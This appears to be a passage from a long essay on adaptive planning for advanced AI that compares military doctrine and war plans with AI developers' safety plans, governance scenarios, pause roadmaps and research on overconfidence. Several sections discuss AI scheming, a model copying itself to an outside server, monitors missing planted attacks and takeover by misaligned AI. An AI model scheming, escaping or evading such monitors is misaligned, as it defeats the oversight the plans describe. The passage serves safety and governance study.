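The US Marine Corps' *MCDP 5* (1997), which is still in force, aims to explain how to prepare when the future is "uncertain and unpredictable". It warns against trying to dictate events too far ahead and against planning in too much detail. The US Army's *ADP 5-0* (2019) repeats both warnings. Its general rule is that the less certain the situation, the fewer details a plan should include. It observes that people often do the opposite. Uncertainty makes them anxious, so they try to cover every possibility.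 This gives them more to be anxious about, and they end up with a plan too elaborate to survive the first setback.

This is very close to Shah's position. But Joint Publication 5-0 (2020), the manual for operations involving several US services, also explains when planners should plan in great detail. It grades plans for possible wars and crises at four levels, from a commander's comparison of some courses of action to a plan with a full set of annexes and a schedule for moving each unit and its supplies. The reasons for choosing the highest level include that the contingency is critical to national security, that its size or timing demands detailed preparation, and that nobody can tell whether the basic idea is feasible without working it out in detail, but they do not include confidence about how the war will go.

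The two manuals are compatible because they mostly cover different details. An army can't script the enemy's moves, but it can count its own ships, and it may not discover that it can't deliver the force its strategy needs until it counts them. A plan for superintelligence would clearly meet the joint manual's test of importance. A developer that followed both manuals would write a great deal about its own computers, staff, tests and authority to stop, and little about what superintelligence will be like.

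Joint doctrine also allows planners to use an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. They must not assume away an enemy's strengths. They have to keep checking each assumption, and where a false one would upset the plan, they often prepare a branch, which is an alternative course within the same operation. Sequels, by contrast, cover the operations that would follow victory, defeat or stalemate.

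A large headquarters often gives these jobs to different people. One group runs the current operation, another prepares branches for the near future, and a third works on sequels. The headquarters therefore plans over several horizons at once, with less detail at the longer ones. Shah's team varies its horizon too, but a military staff would also assign someone to the period beyond five years, even if that person could write only a page.

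Some events will still fit none of the branches. For these, commanders state their intent, a short account of the operation's purpose and the situation they want at the end. A battalion ordered only to hold a bridge may stay there while the enemy crosses at a ford. If the battalion knows it is supposed to keep the enemy out of the town behind it, it can move to the ford without asking. In this approach, which armies call mission command, superiors explain what they want and why, and leave much of the "how" to subordinates. It descends from Prussian army practice in Moltke's time.

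Mission command gives people a purpose to act on when they meet a problem that no planner listed, which is the kind Shah worries about. It also suits his preference for informed judgment over fixed rules. But a commander has to state the purpose precisely enough for subordinates to tell which actions serve it. A developer's employees couldn't work out from "Develop superintelligence safely" whether to delay a launch when a test gives an unclear result. "Don't give a model access to our training systems unless we have good evidence that it isn't scheming" would help them much more.

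### A decision point in June 1944

A decision point is a place and time at which a commander expects to make an important choice. The staff works out what information the commander will need, assigns people to collect it, and calculates the latest time the decision can still be carried out. Eisenhower faced one as supreme commander of the Allied invasion of Normandy.

The landing needed a low tide soon after dawn, and the airborne troops wanted moonlight. Only June 5, 6 and 7 had both. Eisenhower postponed the landing from the 5th to the 6th because of bad weather, and on the evening of the 4th he had to decide again.

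| Part of the decision point | Normandy, 1944 |
|---|---|
| Event | The fleet must sail if it is to land troops on June 6 |
| Information required | Forecast of wind, waves and cloud over the Channel |
| Latest time | Evening of June 4, with a last chance to recall the fleet early on June 5 |
| Branch | Wait for the next suitable tides, around June 19 |

The evening meeting took place about 33 hours before the first troops came ashore. Eisenhower could not wait to see the weather on the 6th, so he had to act on a forecast. His meteorologists had disagreed for days, but they now expected a short break in the storm. A naval commander told him the American ships needed their orders within half an hour. Eisenhower gave the order and confirmed it early the next morning.

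The branch was available but unattractive, because waiting two more weeks would have made the secret harder to keep and there would have been no moonlight. One of the worst June storms in decades hit the Channel on the 19th, but Eisenhower couldn't have known that it would, so it doesn't show that he judged the forecast well. The staff made sure he knew his options and when he had to decide.

The invasion also shows how quickly detail loses its value. Planners had drawn lines on the map showing where the armies should be on each date. For the first seven weeks the armies were far behind schedule. Then the German front collapsed, and by September 12, day 98, they had reached positions planned for day 330. Supply officers had organised supplies around the schedule, so the armies ran short of fuel. The detailed preparations for the landing had been indispensable, but the planners could only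 guess where the armies would be almost a year later.

### Three war plans and what became of them

Germany's Schlieffen Plan of 1914, named after a former chief of staff, is the standard example of a plan that was too rigid. Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, explains that the general staff wanted to avoid a war on two fronts and a long war of attrition. Most of the army would defeat France quickly while a small force held off the Russians, who were expected to mobilise slowly. The planners failed to anticipate strong Belgian resistance, the arrival of British troops and a sudden Russian advance into East Prussia (German History in Documents and Images). The attack on France failed, and Germany had to fight a long war.

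On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he wanted to send the whole army against Russia instead. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke the younger, a nephew of the Moltke who had written about first contact, answered that this was impossible because the existing deployment had taken a year to prepare and a new one couldn't be improvised. The report from London was a misunderstanding, so nobody tested his claim. A former head of the staff's railway section later argued that the trains could have been redirected.

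Timetables were only part of the problem. The general staff had stopped updating its second plan, which sent most of the army east, in 1913, so it had no current version when the Kaiser asked for that deployment. The plan it did have called for seizing the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilisation, which left almost no time for diplomacy, and the chancellor learned of this only on July 31. Germany would have had more freedom if its detailed plan had kept both deployments up to date and the civilians who might have to choose between them had known about it.

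Some caution is needed about the lessons people drew afterwards, because admirers of a failed plan can always blame the changes if it was never followed exactly. The younger Moltke had weakened the right wing of the attack, so the army never fully carried out Schlieffen's original version. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, describes how General Wilhelm Groener and others created a "Schlieffen myth" after the war by idealising Schlieffen and deploring every change to his plan.

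War Plan Orange, the American plan for a war with Japan, fared better. US officers began it in about 1906 and revised it until the end of the 1930s. Many early planners wanted the fleet to cross the Pacific at once and relieve the Philippines. Others thought this reckless, since the fleet would arrive worn out and far from any base. By the mid-1930s the planners had mostly accepted a slower advance in which the fleet would capture islands on the way. In 1921 a Marine officer, Earl Ellis, had described in detail how to seize such islands, and the Marines spent much of the 1930s working out how to land under fire.

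The war didn't follow the plan. Japan crippled the American battleships at Pearl Harbor, aircraft carriers mattered far more than the planners had expected, and the United States was also fighting Germany. Yet from late 1943 American forces advanced through the central Pacific much as the later versions had proposed. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said afterwards that officers had played out the war so often at the Naval War College that only Japan's suicide attacks surprised them. Having won, Nimitz probably remembered the games as more accurate than they were. The long preparation for island landings is stronger evidence that planning helped, because the Marines couldn't have developed those skills in the weeks after Pearl Harbor.

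The plan was useful largely because officers kept arguing about it. They had more than thirty years to do so, and their navy repeatedly war-gamed the same conflict against a known opponent. A developer that revises its plan every six months might produce only two or three versions before it has to use one.

The United States had a good plan for the first part of the Iraq war but, in doctrinal terms, a weak sequel. American and allied troops invaded in March 2003 and took Baghdad in three weeks. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, writes that the United States easily won the military battle but didn't think enough about the consequences of victory, which led to a political vacuum.

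The planners had assumed that Iraq's police and ministries would keep working, that much of its army would be available to help, and that other countries would send large numbers of troops. Some expected to cut the American force to about 30,000 by the autumn. Instead, looters wrecked most of the ministries, many police officers went home, and in May the occupation authority formally dissolved the army. The assumptions failed within weeks, and the Americans had no adequate branch plan for any of these failures.

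The State Department had sponsored lengthy studies of post-war Iraq, but they had little influence on the military plan. The Pentagon set up its office for post-war administration only two months before the invasion. That office prepared for refugees, burning oil fields and chemical attacks, which mostly didn't happen. American doctrine at the time already called for branches, sequels and tested assumptions, so having the right doctrine was not enough.

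Popper, who helped develop robust decision making at RAND, identifies several habits that hinder adaptive planning. One is "victory disease", a term Japanese officials used for their war staffs' tendency, after early successes, to read unclear evidence as encouraging. Another is that junior analysts know how shaky their information is, but their doubts get lost as they summarise it for their superiors. Even scenarios can become rigid. Popper says the US armed services negotiated a common set with great effort and then didn't want to reopen it, so they stopped considering any uncertainty the scenarios left out.

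### What AI developers could borrow

Popper observes that capable officials normally think of a Plan B only once things go wrong. Developers could prepare theirs earlier. Hobbhahn's sketch already covers what to do if models' reasoning stops being readable. A company could add who would declare that this had happened and how many weeks before the next training run that person must decide.

Armies also usually name the person who decides. Even where the safety team only advises, as at Google DeepMind, a company can record what information must reach the chief executive and what happens if he or she doesn't decide in time. The team could send the main reasons a test might be wrong along with its result, so that doubts aren't lost in the way Popper describes.

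Rehearsal may be the easiest practice to copy. Before Normandy, the Allies practised landings on the English coast. During one exercise in April 1944, German torpedo boats killed about 750 Americans, partly because the ships and their headquarters were using different radio frequencies and many soldiers hadn't learned to wear their life belts properly. The Allies corrected both faults before the invasion. A developer could rehearse much more safely by pretending, on an ordinary workday, that a model had copied itself to an outside server, and timing how long staff took to find someone with the authority to shut the model down.

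The comparison is also weaker because doctrine grew out of centuries of campaigns, while nobody has yet dealt with a superintelligence. Planners of nuclear war also had no experience to correct them, and their record isn't reassuring. Eisenhower had argued that defence needed "one single basic scheme, under single direction". In 1960 the US armed forces completed their first unified plan for nuclear war, which combined attacks on the Soviet Union, China and their allies and made it very hard to leave any of these countries out. Even without experience of nuclear war, the commandant of the Marines could see a serious fault from reading the plan, and he objected that China might not even be in the war. The Kennedy administration had the plan rewritten so that a president could hold back some of the attacks.

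AI development also lacks a single commander like Eisenhower. Each chief executive commands only one company, so even a good plan at one developer may fail because of what another does. Armies have rivals too, but no rival was racing Eisenhower to land in Normandy, so he could postpone the landing by a day. A developer that waits for better evidence may expect a less careful company to go ahead. If so, its plan needs a separate branch for waiting, covering how long the developer will hold back alone and what it will ask governments to do in the meantime.

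Mission command also works only when subordinates share the commander's purpose, and officers spend years building the trust this requires. Developers increasingly want AI systems to do the safety research, and Shah and colleagues recommend treating those systems as possibly untrustworthy insiders. A company can't safely give such a system a goal and leave the method open. It would have to specify and check the work much more closely than a good general would, at least until it had solid evidence that the system shared its aims.

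Armies can also often survive a failed plan. Before the Normandy landings, Eisenhower wrote a short note to release if they failed, saying that he had withdrawn the troops and any blame was his alone. He could write it because the Allies would still have had an army in England. If a misaligned superintelligence took control, people might be unable to recover. When a step carries that risk, a developer can't count on learning from first contact as Moltke did, so its last decision point would have to come before that step.

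## Adaptive plans proposed for advanced AI

Eisenhower had a second date ready in case the weather didn't clear. Several writers have tried to work out a similar backup plan for AI. One of them, Michael Dickens, starts from the research agenda that Shah and his colleagues published in April 2025.

### Eight conditions or three routes

Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, calls Google DeepMind's agenda the best safety plan he knows of from a leading developer. He then counts eight conditions that it needs, and says there are many more:

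1. Capabilities improve fairly predictably, without very large jumps.
2. Once a new capability appears, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Somebody can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out dangerous capabilities if a model has them.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or people can easily spot that it isn't, or it doesn't need to be.
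6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable.
7. An AI good enough to solve alignment isn't already a threat to humanity.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment at all.

Dickens calls a plan like this "depth-first" because each step relies on the ones before. He wants developers to add "breadth-first" plans, in which they take several actions and each can still work if the assumption behind another is false. The fifth condition already has some breadth, since any of three things would satisfy it. The agenda's pairing of training with monitoring also has some.

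Invented numbers can illustrate why he prefers breadth. If each of the eight conditions independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is only 43%. If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%.

Both calculations assume that the conditions are independent, and this is their weak point, as it was with Hobbhahn's two monitors. If the conditions tend to hold or fail together, a plan that needs all of them is more likely to work than calculated, while a plan that needs only one is less likely to work.

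| | Independent | Always hold or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Eight conditions at 90%, all needed | 43% | 90% |
| Three routes at 50%, one needed | 87.5% | 50% |

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance of something that would defeat all three routes, such as company leaders refusing to slow down for any reason. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one works falls from 87.5% to 70%.

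Pursuing several routes at once also takes money and attention. If a company divides its safety team among three routes and each then has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 49%, slightly lower than the 50% chance of a single route.

Dickens goes too far when he says that the whole plan fails if any one condition is false, because a false condition is much less dangerous if the company notices in time to stop. Some of his conditions are easy to monitor. For example, Google knows how much computing power it uses for alignment, so it could set a minimum and report whether it meets that minimum. The eighth condition is much harder to monitor, because people might not learn that it is false until the AI has tried and failed, or has produced a solution that only looks right.

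He asks companies to say what they will do if a step in their main plan fails. He also wants governments to require plans for a list of possible futures, including different speeds of AI progress. He wrote most of the post soon after the agenda came out and says he isn't sure what companies' plans look like now.

### Four strategies for governments

The broadest published plan, according to Dickens, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They rate each on four dangers, including "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something harmful such as a permanent global dictatorship.

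| Scenario | What it requires | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, and later use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The US keeps its lead, secures its models, avoids war and aligns its AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Governments mostly stay out, and defences keep up with misuse | High | High | Medium | Medium |
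| Threat of sabotage | Rival states can see and disrupt each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' judgments, and someone who thought alignment was easy would fill in the table differently. The requirements are more useful, because readers can check them without sharing the authors' pessimism. A national project has to meet seven challenges, including turning its lead in AI into a decisive advantage over other countries and preventing a power grab at home. Sabotage works as a deterrent only if security falls within a narrow range, good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough for a rival state to see what is going on and interfere.

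Barnett and Scher favour the first scenario. They distinguish the off switch, which is the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop, from the halt. People who disagree about whether to stop could still agree to build the switch. But Barnett and Scher list "Not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks. The halt could last for decades, and researchers would have to learn how to make AI safe before it could end. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to keep options open, but without trying to slow AI down. They want the United States to prioritise measures that would help it avoid disaster whichever course AI takes.

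Barnett and Scher also consider how one scenario could turn into another. They ask, for example, how a national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous. Signposts are meant to provide this kind of warning, but Barnett and Scher leave the question as one of about 400 for further research. They have drawn something like the Dutch metro map, but haven't worked out the points at which to switch from one path to another.

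### When a leading developer would pause

In a supplementary roadmap for the AI Futures Project, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who helped write Plan A, address what a developer should do if governments don't act. They call the roadmap "a very rough draft representing in progress thinking" and ask readers to treat it as internal research notes.

They assume that a responsible company is ahead of its rivals by somewhere between one and twelve months. Its leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but are inclined to keep going. The company then passes through four phases:

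1. **Preparation** lasts until AI roughly triples what the company's AI researchers can get done.
2. **Mitigation** follows, as the company keeps making its AI more capable, guards against scheming and gets as much safety work out of the AI as it can.
3. **The pause** uses up most of the company's lead on making the AI trustworthy.
4. **Handoff** comes when the company lets its AIs manage further development, including the safety of their successors.

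By default, the pause starts when the AI is capable enough that, if it were also aligned, it could take over AI research and safety research. The reasoning is that a later pause makes better use of the company's lead, because a more capable AI does more safety work each month, but that making the AI much more capable than this would add danger without adding much work that people could check. The plan also lists reasons to choose a different point.

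| Pause earlier if | Pause later if |
|---|---|
| The company can't keep control of AI that capable | It can control smarter AI, and safety research is waiting for better AI rather than for people to check the work |
| It has an unusually large lead | It has strong evidence that somewhat smarter AI won't scheme |
| Rivals progress mainly by stealing its work, so slowing down slows them too | It needs more capable AI for some ending other than handoff |
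| | Its leaders would keep training regardless, so the safety team has to wait for better AI |

Greenblatt and Larsen think a company with a small lead should usually accept some risk of losing control early on to have more time later, so the first reason for an early pause isn't decisive.

The length of the pause depends on evidence too. Signs of scheming would lengthen it, and rivals catching up would shorten it. If the company is six months ahead and keeps two months in reserve so that its AIs don't have to rush after handoff, it can pause for four months. If its rivals turn out to be only three months behind, it can pause for one.

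The roadmap's phases begin when AI reaches certain abilities, whether that takes six months or ten years, while Shah's planning horizon depends on the calendar. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, an earlier playbook for an imaginary developer, also ends its planning horizon at events, such as AI making the company's human researchers obsolete.

The roadmap also sketches a branch in which a company stops making its AI more capable while its rivals continue. The company would let them overtake it, put all its resources into safety research and give the results to whoever ends up in the lead. The authors call this "self immolation" and doubt that any chief executive would agree to it.

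Recognising the main trigger is the hardest part. Larsen, who stressed how uncertain he was, gave an 80% range of 5 to 100 times for how much AI would be speeding up AI research when the pause should begin. The authors expect real companies to do worse than the roadmap. They expect companies to continue past the point where they should pause and drift into a handoff that nobody decided on. Even for a company that follows the roadmap, they think takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, because a few months' lead leaves too little time for safety work. An adaptive plan can be the best option for a company already in this situation without justifying the decision to enter it.

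### A registry of responses

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits developers with setting clear internal triggers but finds three gaps in their safety policies. First, the policies treat each type of danger separately, so they have no cross-domain triggers. A cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, for example, might not count as either a cyber or a biological emergency. Second, they rely mainly on tests of the models, so they lack external signposts such as actual harm to users. Third, they don't commit anyone in advance to a course of action, so other organisations can't plan around what a company would do in a crisis.

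Isaak Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to fill these gaps. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel, for example one in which a model copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself further. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerned them, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps. It might find that a developer expects a cloud company to shut down a rogue model, while the cloud company expects to wait for a court order.

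Organisations that filed good plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or a better chance at government contracts. They could also post a bond, a sum of money they would lose if they failed to act when one of their triggers was met.

The size of the bond matters. Suppose a developer has promised to shut down a service under certain conditions, and the shutdown would cost it $2 billion. A $500 million bond wouldn't change the decision of a company that cares only about money. If the authority had only a 50% chance of proving that the conditions had been met, the bond would have to exceed $4 billion. But a company that might lose billions has good reason to file a vague trigger or one it will never reach. Bonds would therefore have to be combined with rewards for specific plans and someone able to judge the plans.

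Mengesha draws on experiments in which groups had to invest together to avoid crossing a dangerous climate threshold. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold was, even though they understood the stakes. This is a good argument for stating thresholds clearly, but it gives weaker support for the registry. Companies would learn from a registry what the others planned to do, but not where the danger began, which was what the players didn't know.

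He calls the proposal tentative and lists ways it could go wrong, including companies filing detailed plans they don't intend to follow. He thinks a country would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises to get started. That seems realistic, and even an exercise without bonds could reveal that two organisations were each waiting for the other.

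### Computer models of AI policy

Robust decision making would be a natural way to choose among such responses. Analysts could test audits, licences or limits on chips against uncertain factors such as the speed of progress, the number of secret projects and the willingness of companies to obey rules. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes simulation as one of the most underused tools in AI governance, useful for finding unintended consequences before a rule takes effect.

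People have proposed adaptive plans for advanced AI several times, but little of what they proposed exists. One reason may be that no theory predicts the effects of AI policy as physics predicts the flow of a river. Analysts on the Colorado River knew that water released from one reservoir would reach the next, but nobody knows how much a licensing law would slow a determined company. Anyone modeling AI policy would therefore have to guess how the variables are related as well as what their values are. They could build several models that assume different relationships, as Lempert recommends, though all of them might omit the same factor.

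The closest attempt so far uses people's ratings instead of a simulation. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked what a government would need to be able to do in four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyber threats. They picked three yes-or-no features for each kind, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios with every combination to avoid the bias in an American set of 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism.

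This produced 28 scenarios and 65 capabilities, or 1,820 pairs to assess. The team had time for only 13 of the capabilities and rated each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might have, which suggests a government could start on both before settling its priorities. But when the team counted only measures that could decide the outcome of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use qualified in 32%. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government that had most of them could still fail.

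Mengesha and colleagues treat these rankings as tentative, which is appropriate given how few ratings they are based on. They also deliberately left out triggers, so a government could use the method to identify which capabilities it needs, but not when to start funding them.

RAND has gathered more experience by having people act out crises. Girven reports that its staff ran 52 two-hour exercises using nine scenarios about AGI, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes one series, in which 119 participants responded to the simulated accidental release of a virus designed by AI. Organisers can see where officials hesitate, which no computer model would show them. But nine scenarios are few compared with the thousands in the Colorado study, and a policy that works in all nine could still fail in many others.

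### Where the detail goes

These proposals contain plenty of detail, but they differ from the plans Shah objects to because most of it concerns what must be true for an action to work and what to do if it isn't. The difference is clearest within the AI Futures Project's own work. Its scenario includes a citizen's dividend for 2035, while its roadmap has hardly any dates and a long list of reasons to change course, which is still useful to a reader who finds the dividend absurd.

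The proposals are much weaker at specifying the numbers that would trigger a response. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They would have planners revise any assumption of slow progress once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or once it substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Both thresholds could be checked, although AI developers hold most of the data for the second. However, the only response they prescribe is this revision, and they accept that there may be no time for it if AGI arrives in the late 2020s.

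Shah's objection is stronger here, because setting a threshold requires some of the foresight that he says nobody has. If Greenblatt and Larsen had told companies to pause when AI speeds up research by exactly 20 times, that would have been false precision. A range from 5 to 100 better reflects the uncertainty, but a company still has to pick a point within it, and the right one depends on which mistake it fears more. Pausing at 5 could use up its lead on AI that is too weak to do the safety work, while at 100 the AI could already be beyond its control.

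## Whether detail makes people overconfident

If Thomas Larsen had given a single number instead of a range from 5 to 100, some readers would probably have trusted it more than he did. Shah's side worries that detailed plans in general lead people to trust them too much. Researchers have tested parts of this claim on students, doctors, forecasters and military officers, but not all kinds of detail have the same effect.

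Suppose a developer writes, "We will test the model, limit its access and monitor it, which will cut the risk of sabotage to 1.3%." The sentence has several steps, an exact number and a confident tone. The developer could add, "If the monitors miss more than one planted attack in twenty, we will take the model offline." This condition makes the plan more detailed, but it also shows readers how the plan could fail.

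### Many steps

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations that year. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high guesses) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

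The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman, who published these results in 1983, thought the invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a cause. Expertise did little to prevent the error. When they asked internists to rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability, an average of 91% ranked a rare symptom combined with a typical one above the rare symptom alone. Yudkowsky, who has asked developers for plans, used the Istanbul result in *Conjunction Fallacy* to warn readers about futurists who add many details to their predictions.

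The Istanbul estimates contradict each other, but they don't show which group was wrong. Forecasters who saw only the shorter statement may not have thought of Poland, in which case the detail reminded the others of a real danger. People also make the error less often when they consider each part separately. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When other students answered in numbers of men out of 100, and first estimated how many were over 55, only 11% made the mistake.

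A plan also differs from a prediction because some of its details may be branches, which make it less dependent on every step succeeding. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to be too hopeful about plans that need a series of steps to succeed, even when each step is likely, and this is the kind of plan Dickens objects to. They also thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something was feasible, as long as people didn't rely on them to judge probabilities.

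People are also often too optimistic about their own plans, even when they know that similar work has taken longer than expected, a tendency called the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 Canadian students when they would hand in their honours theses. The 33 who finished before the study ended had predicted an average of 34 days but took an average of 55.5. The students also gave a date assuming everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished by then.

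In one experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about how the work would go and 3% were about what might go wrong. The students were 84% sure of their predictions, but only 44% finished by the time they had predicted. *Backward planning* cites later studies that found the same optimism about many kinds of personal and professional work.

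This fits Shah's worry, but Buehler and his co-authors didn't compare detailed plans with sketchy ones. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans made a similar comparison in 2004 and found that people who listed the parts of a task predicted it would take longer than people who didn't. Listing the parts probably reminded them of work they would otherwise have overlooked. A developer that breaks "secure the data centre" into forty jobs might likewise realise that it can't finish by July.

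Buehler and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by giving 123 students a short computer exercise. Students who only recalled earlier assignments were still too optimistic. Others had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and describe how that could happen. Of this group, 60% finished by the date they predicted, compared with 29% of students who got no such prompt. Their predictions were no longer systematically optimistic, but they were still wrong by about two days on average, as in the other groups. A developer could use its own missed deadlines in the same way, though it has no earlier superintelligence to learn from.

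### Exact numbers

People tend to take exact numbers as a sign of confidence. In a 2014 study, Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer showed volunteers answers such as "2,611 miles" and "2,600 miles". The volunteers thought the people who gave the more exact answers were more confident. In a second experiment, 163 people playing a price-guessing game chose advisers from an audience that had suggested figures such as $60 or $63. They preferred those who gave exact figures, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, pointed out that a charlatan could exploit this preference.

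The preference makes some sense, because someone who says $63 may have seen the price tag. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates also tended to be more accurate. Precision misleads when the speaker has no such knowledge and the listener can't tell. If the listener can tell, it may not help the speaker, since research cited in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* suggests that precision adds to credibility only if it seems warranted. Readers who know that nobody can measure the risk of sabotage to a tenth of a percent might trust a developer less for writing 1.3%.

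Vague words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report meant that the chances were not too good, but Kennedy found the phrase encouraging.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured how much information people lose by making probability estimates vaguer. It used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. It scored each forecast by the square of its distance from the result, so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The study then rounded the forecasts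 to the midpoints of broader probability ranges and scored them again.

| Forecasts rounded to | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven categories used by US intelligence | 0.7% | 6% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three categories (low, medium and high) | 12% | 236% |
| Two categories (likely and unlikely) | 31% | 562% |

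The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their errors were small before rounding. A forecaster who gives a 97% chance to events that happen 97% of the time gets an average score of about 0.029. Rounding to three categories turns each 97% into 83% and raises the score to about 0.048, which is 64% worse. For someone who correctly says 60%, rounding to 50% makes the score only 4% worse. Rounding therefore does the most harm to the scores of people who are nearly certain and have good reason to be.

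For most forecasters, seven well-chosen categories were almost as good as numbers. Words would probably do worse in practice, because the researchers assumed that everyone would read each phrase as the middle of its category, and Kennedy's reading shows how far off people can be. The results favour saying 35% over saying "moderate", but they give little support to figures as exact as 37.4%, because three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5%.

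On average, people made these forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and they could learn from the results. Estimates of whether superintelligence will escape control have neither a short time horizon nor past results to learn from. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be justified, but that in geopolitical forecasting vaguer scales lose information from the most accurate people.

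*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numbers lead officials to act too readily, and found that they made officials more willing to wait for more information. The 407 participants were national security officials, most of them senior US military officers, who read about operations such as a hostage rescue. Some were told that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others that the chance was 65%. In one group of 199 officials, support for the rescue averaged 5.3 out of 7 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting averaged 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. In the other group, numbers also made officials more willing to wait but made little difference to their support for acting.

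This is the opposite of what critics of numbers feared. Officials may have read "likely" as more than 65%, in which case the number corrected a misunderstanding. But the researchers compared words with round numbers. They didn't test whether "65%" makes people more confident than "between 50% and 80%", a comparison closer to the choice an honest developer faces.

The officials also estimated probabilities themselves, on questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. These results gave the critics some support. According to Friedman and colleagues, people who answered in numbers were more overconfident than people who answered in words, especially if they were poor at estimating.

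Friedman later ran a larger study with 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, described in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). This time the officials were very overconfident whether they used words or numbers, with no meaningful difference between the two. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. These were quick survey answers, so a team that spent months on a safety plan might do better. But the results suggest that leaving out numbers isn't enough to stop a developer from being overconfident. Collman and colleagues similarly argue that a vague safety framework can rest on an overconfident assumption.

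### A plan for good weather

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, a company representing the seven oil firms that owned the Alaska pipeline, was responsible for the immediate response and had a 248-page contingency plan. The sociologist Lee Clarke went to Alaska that July to find out why the plan had failed. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) compares the plan with what happened.

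| | Alyeska's scenario for a large spill | March 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 200,000 barrels | About 260,000 barrels |
| Weather | Winds of 5 knots | Calm at first, then winds of 70 miles an hour by the third day |
| Floating barriers to contain the oil | At the site within 5 hours | Around the ship after about 35 hours |
| Communication | No confusion | Alyeska's president allegedly didn't believe the first call and went back to sleep |

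Alyeska's planners had worked out where all the oil would go. Crews would recover 50% at sea and 15% from the shore, 15% would evaporate, 15% would disperse naturally, and 5% would remain in the environment. The barge that was supposed to carry the barriers was empty on the night of the accident, because the company was about to replace it. Crews had 4,000 gallons of chemicals that break up oil slicks and needed nearly 500,000.

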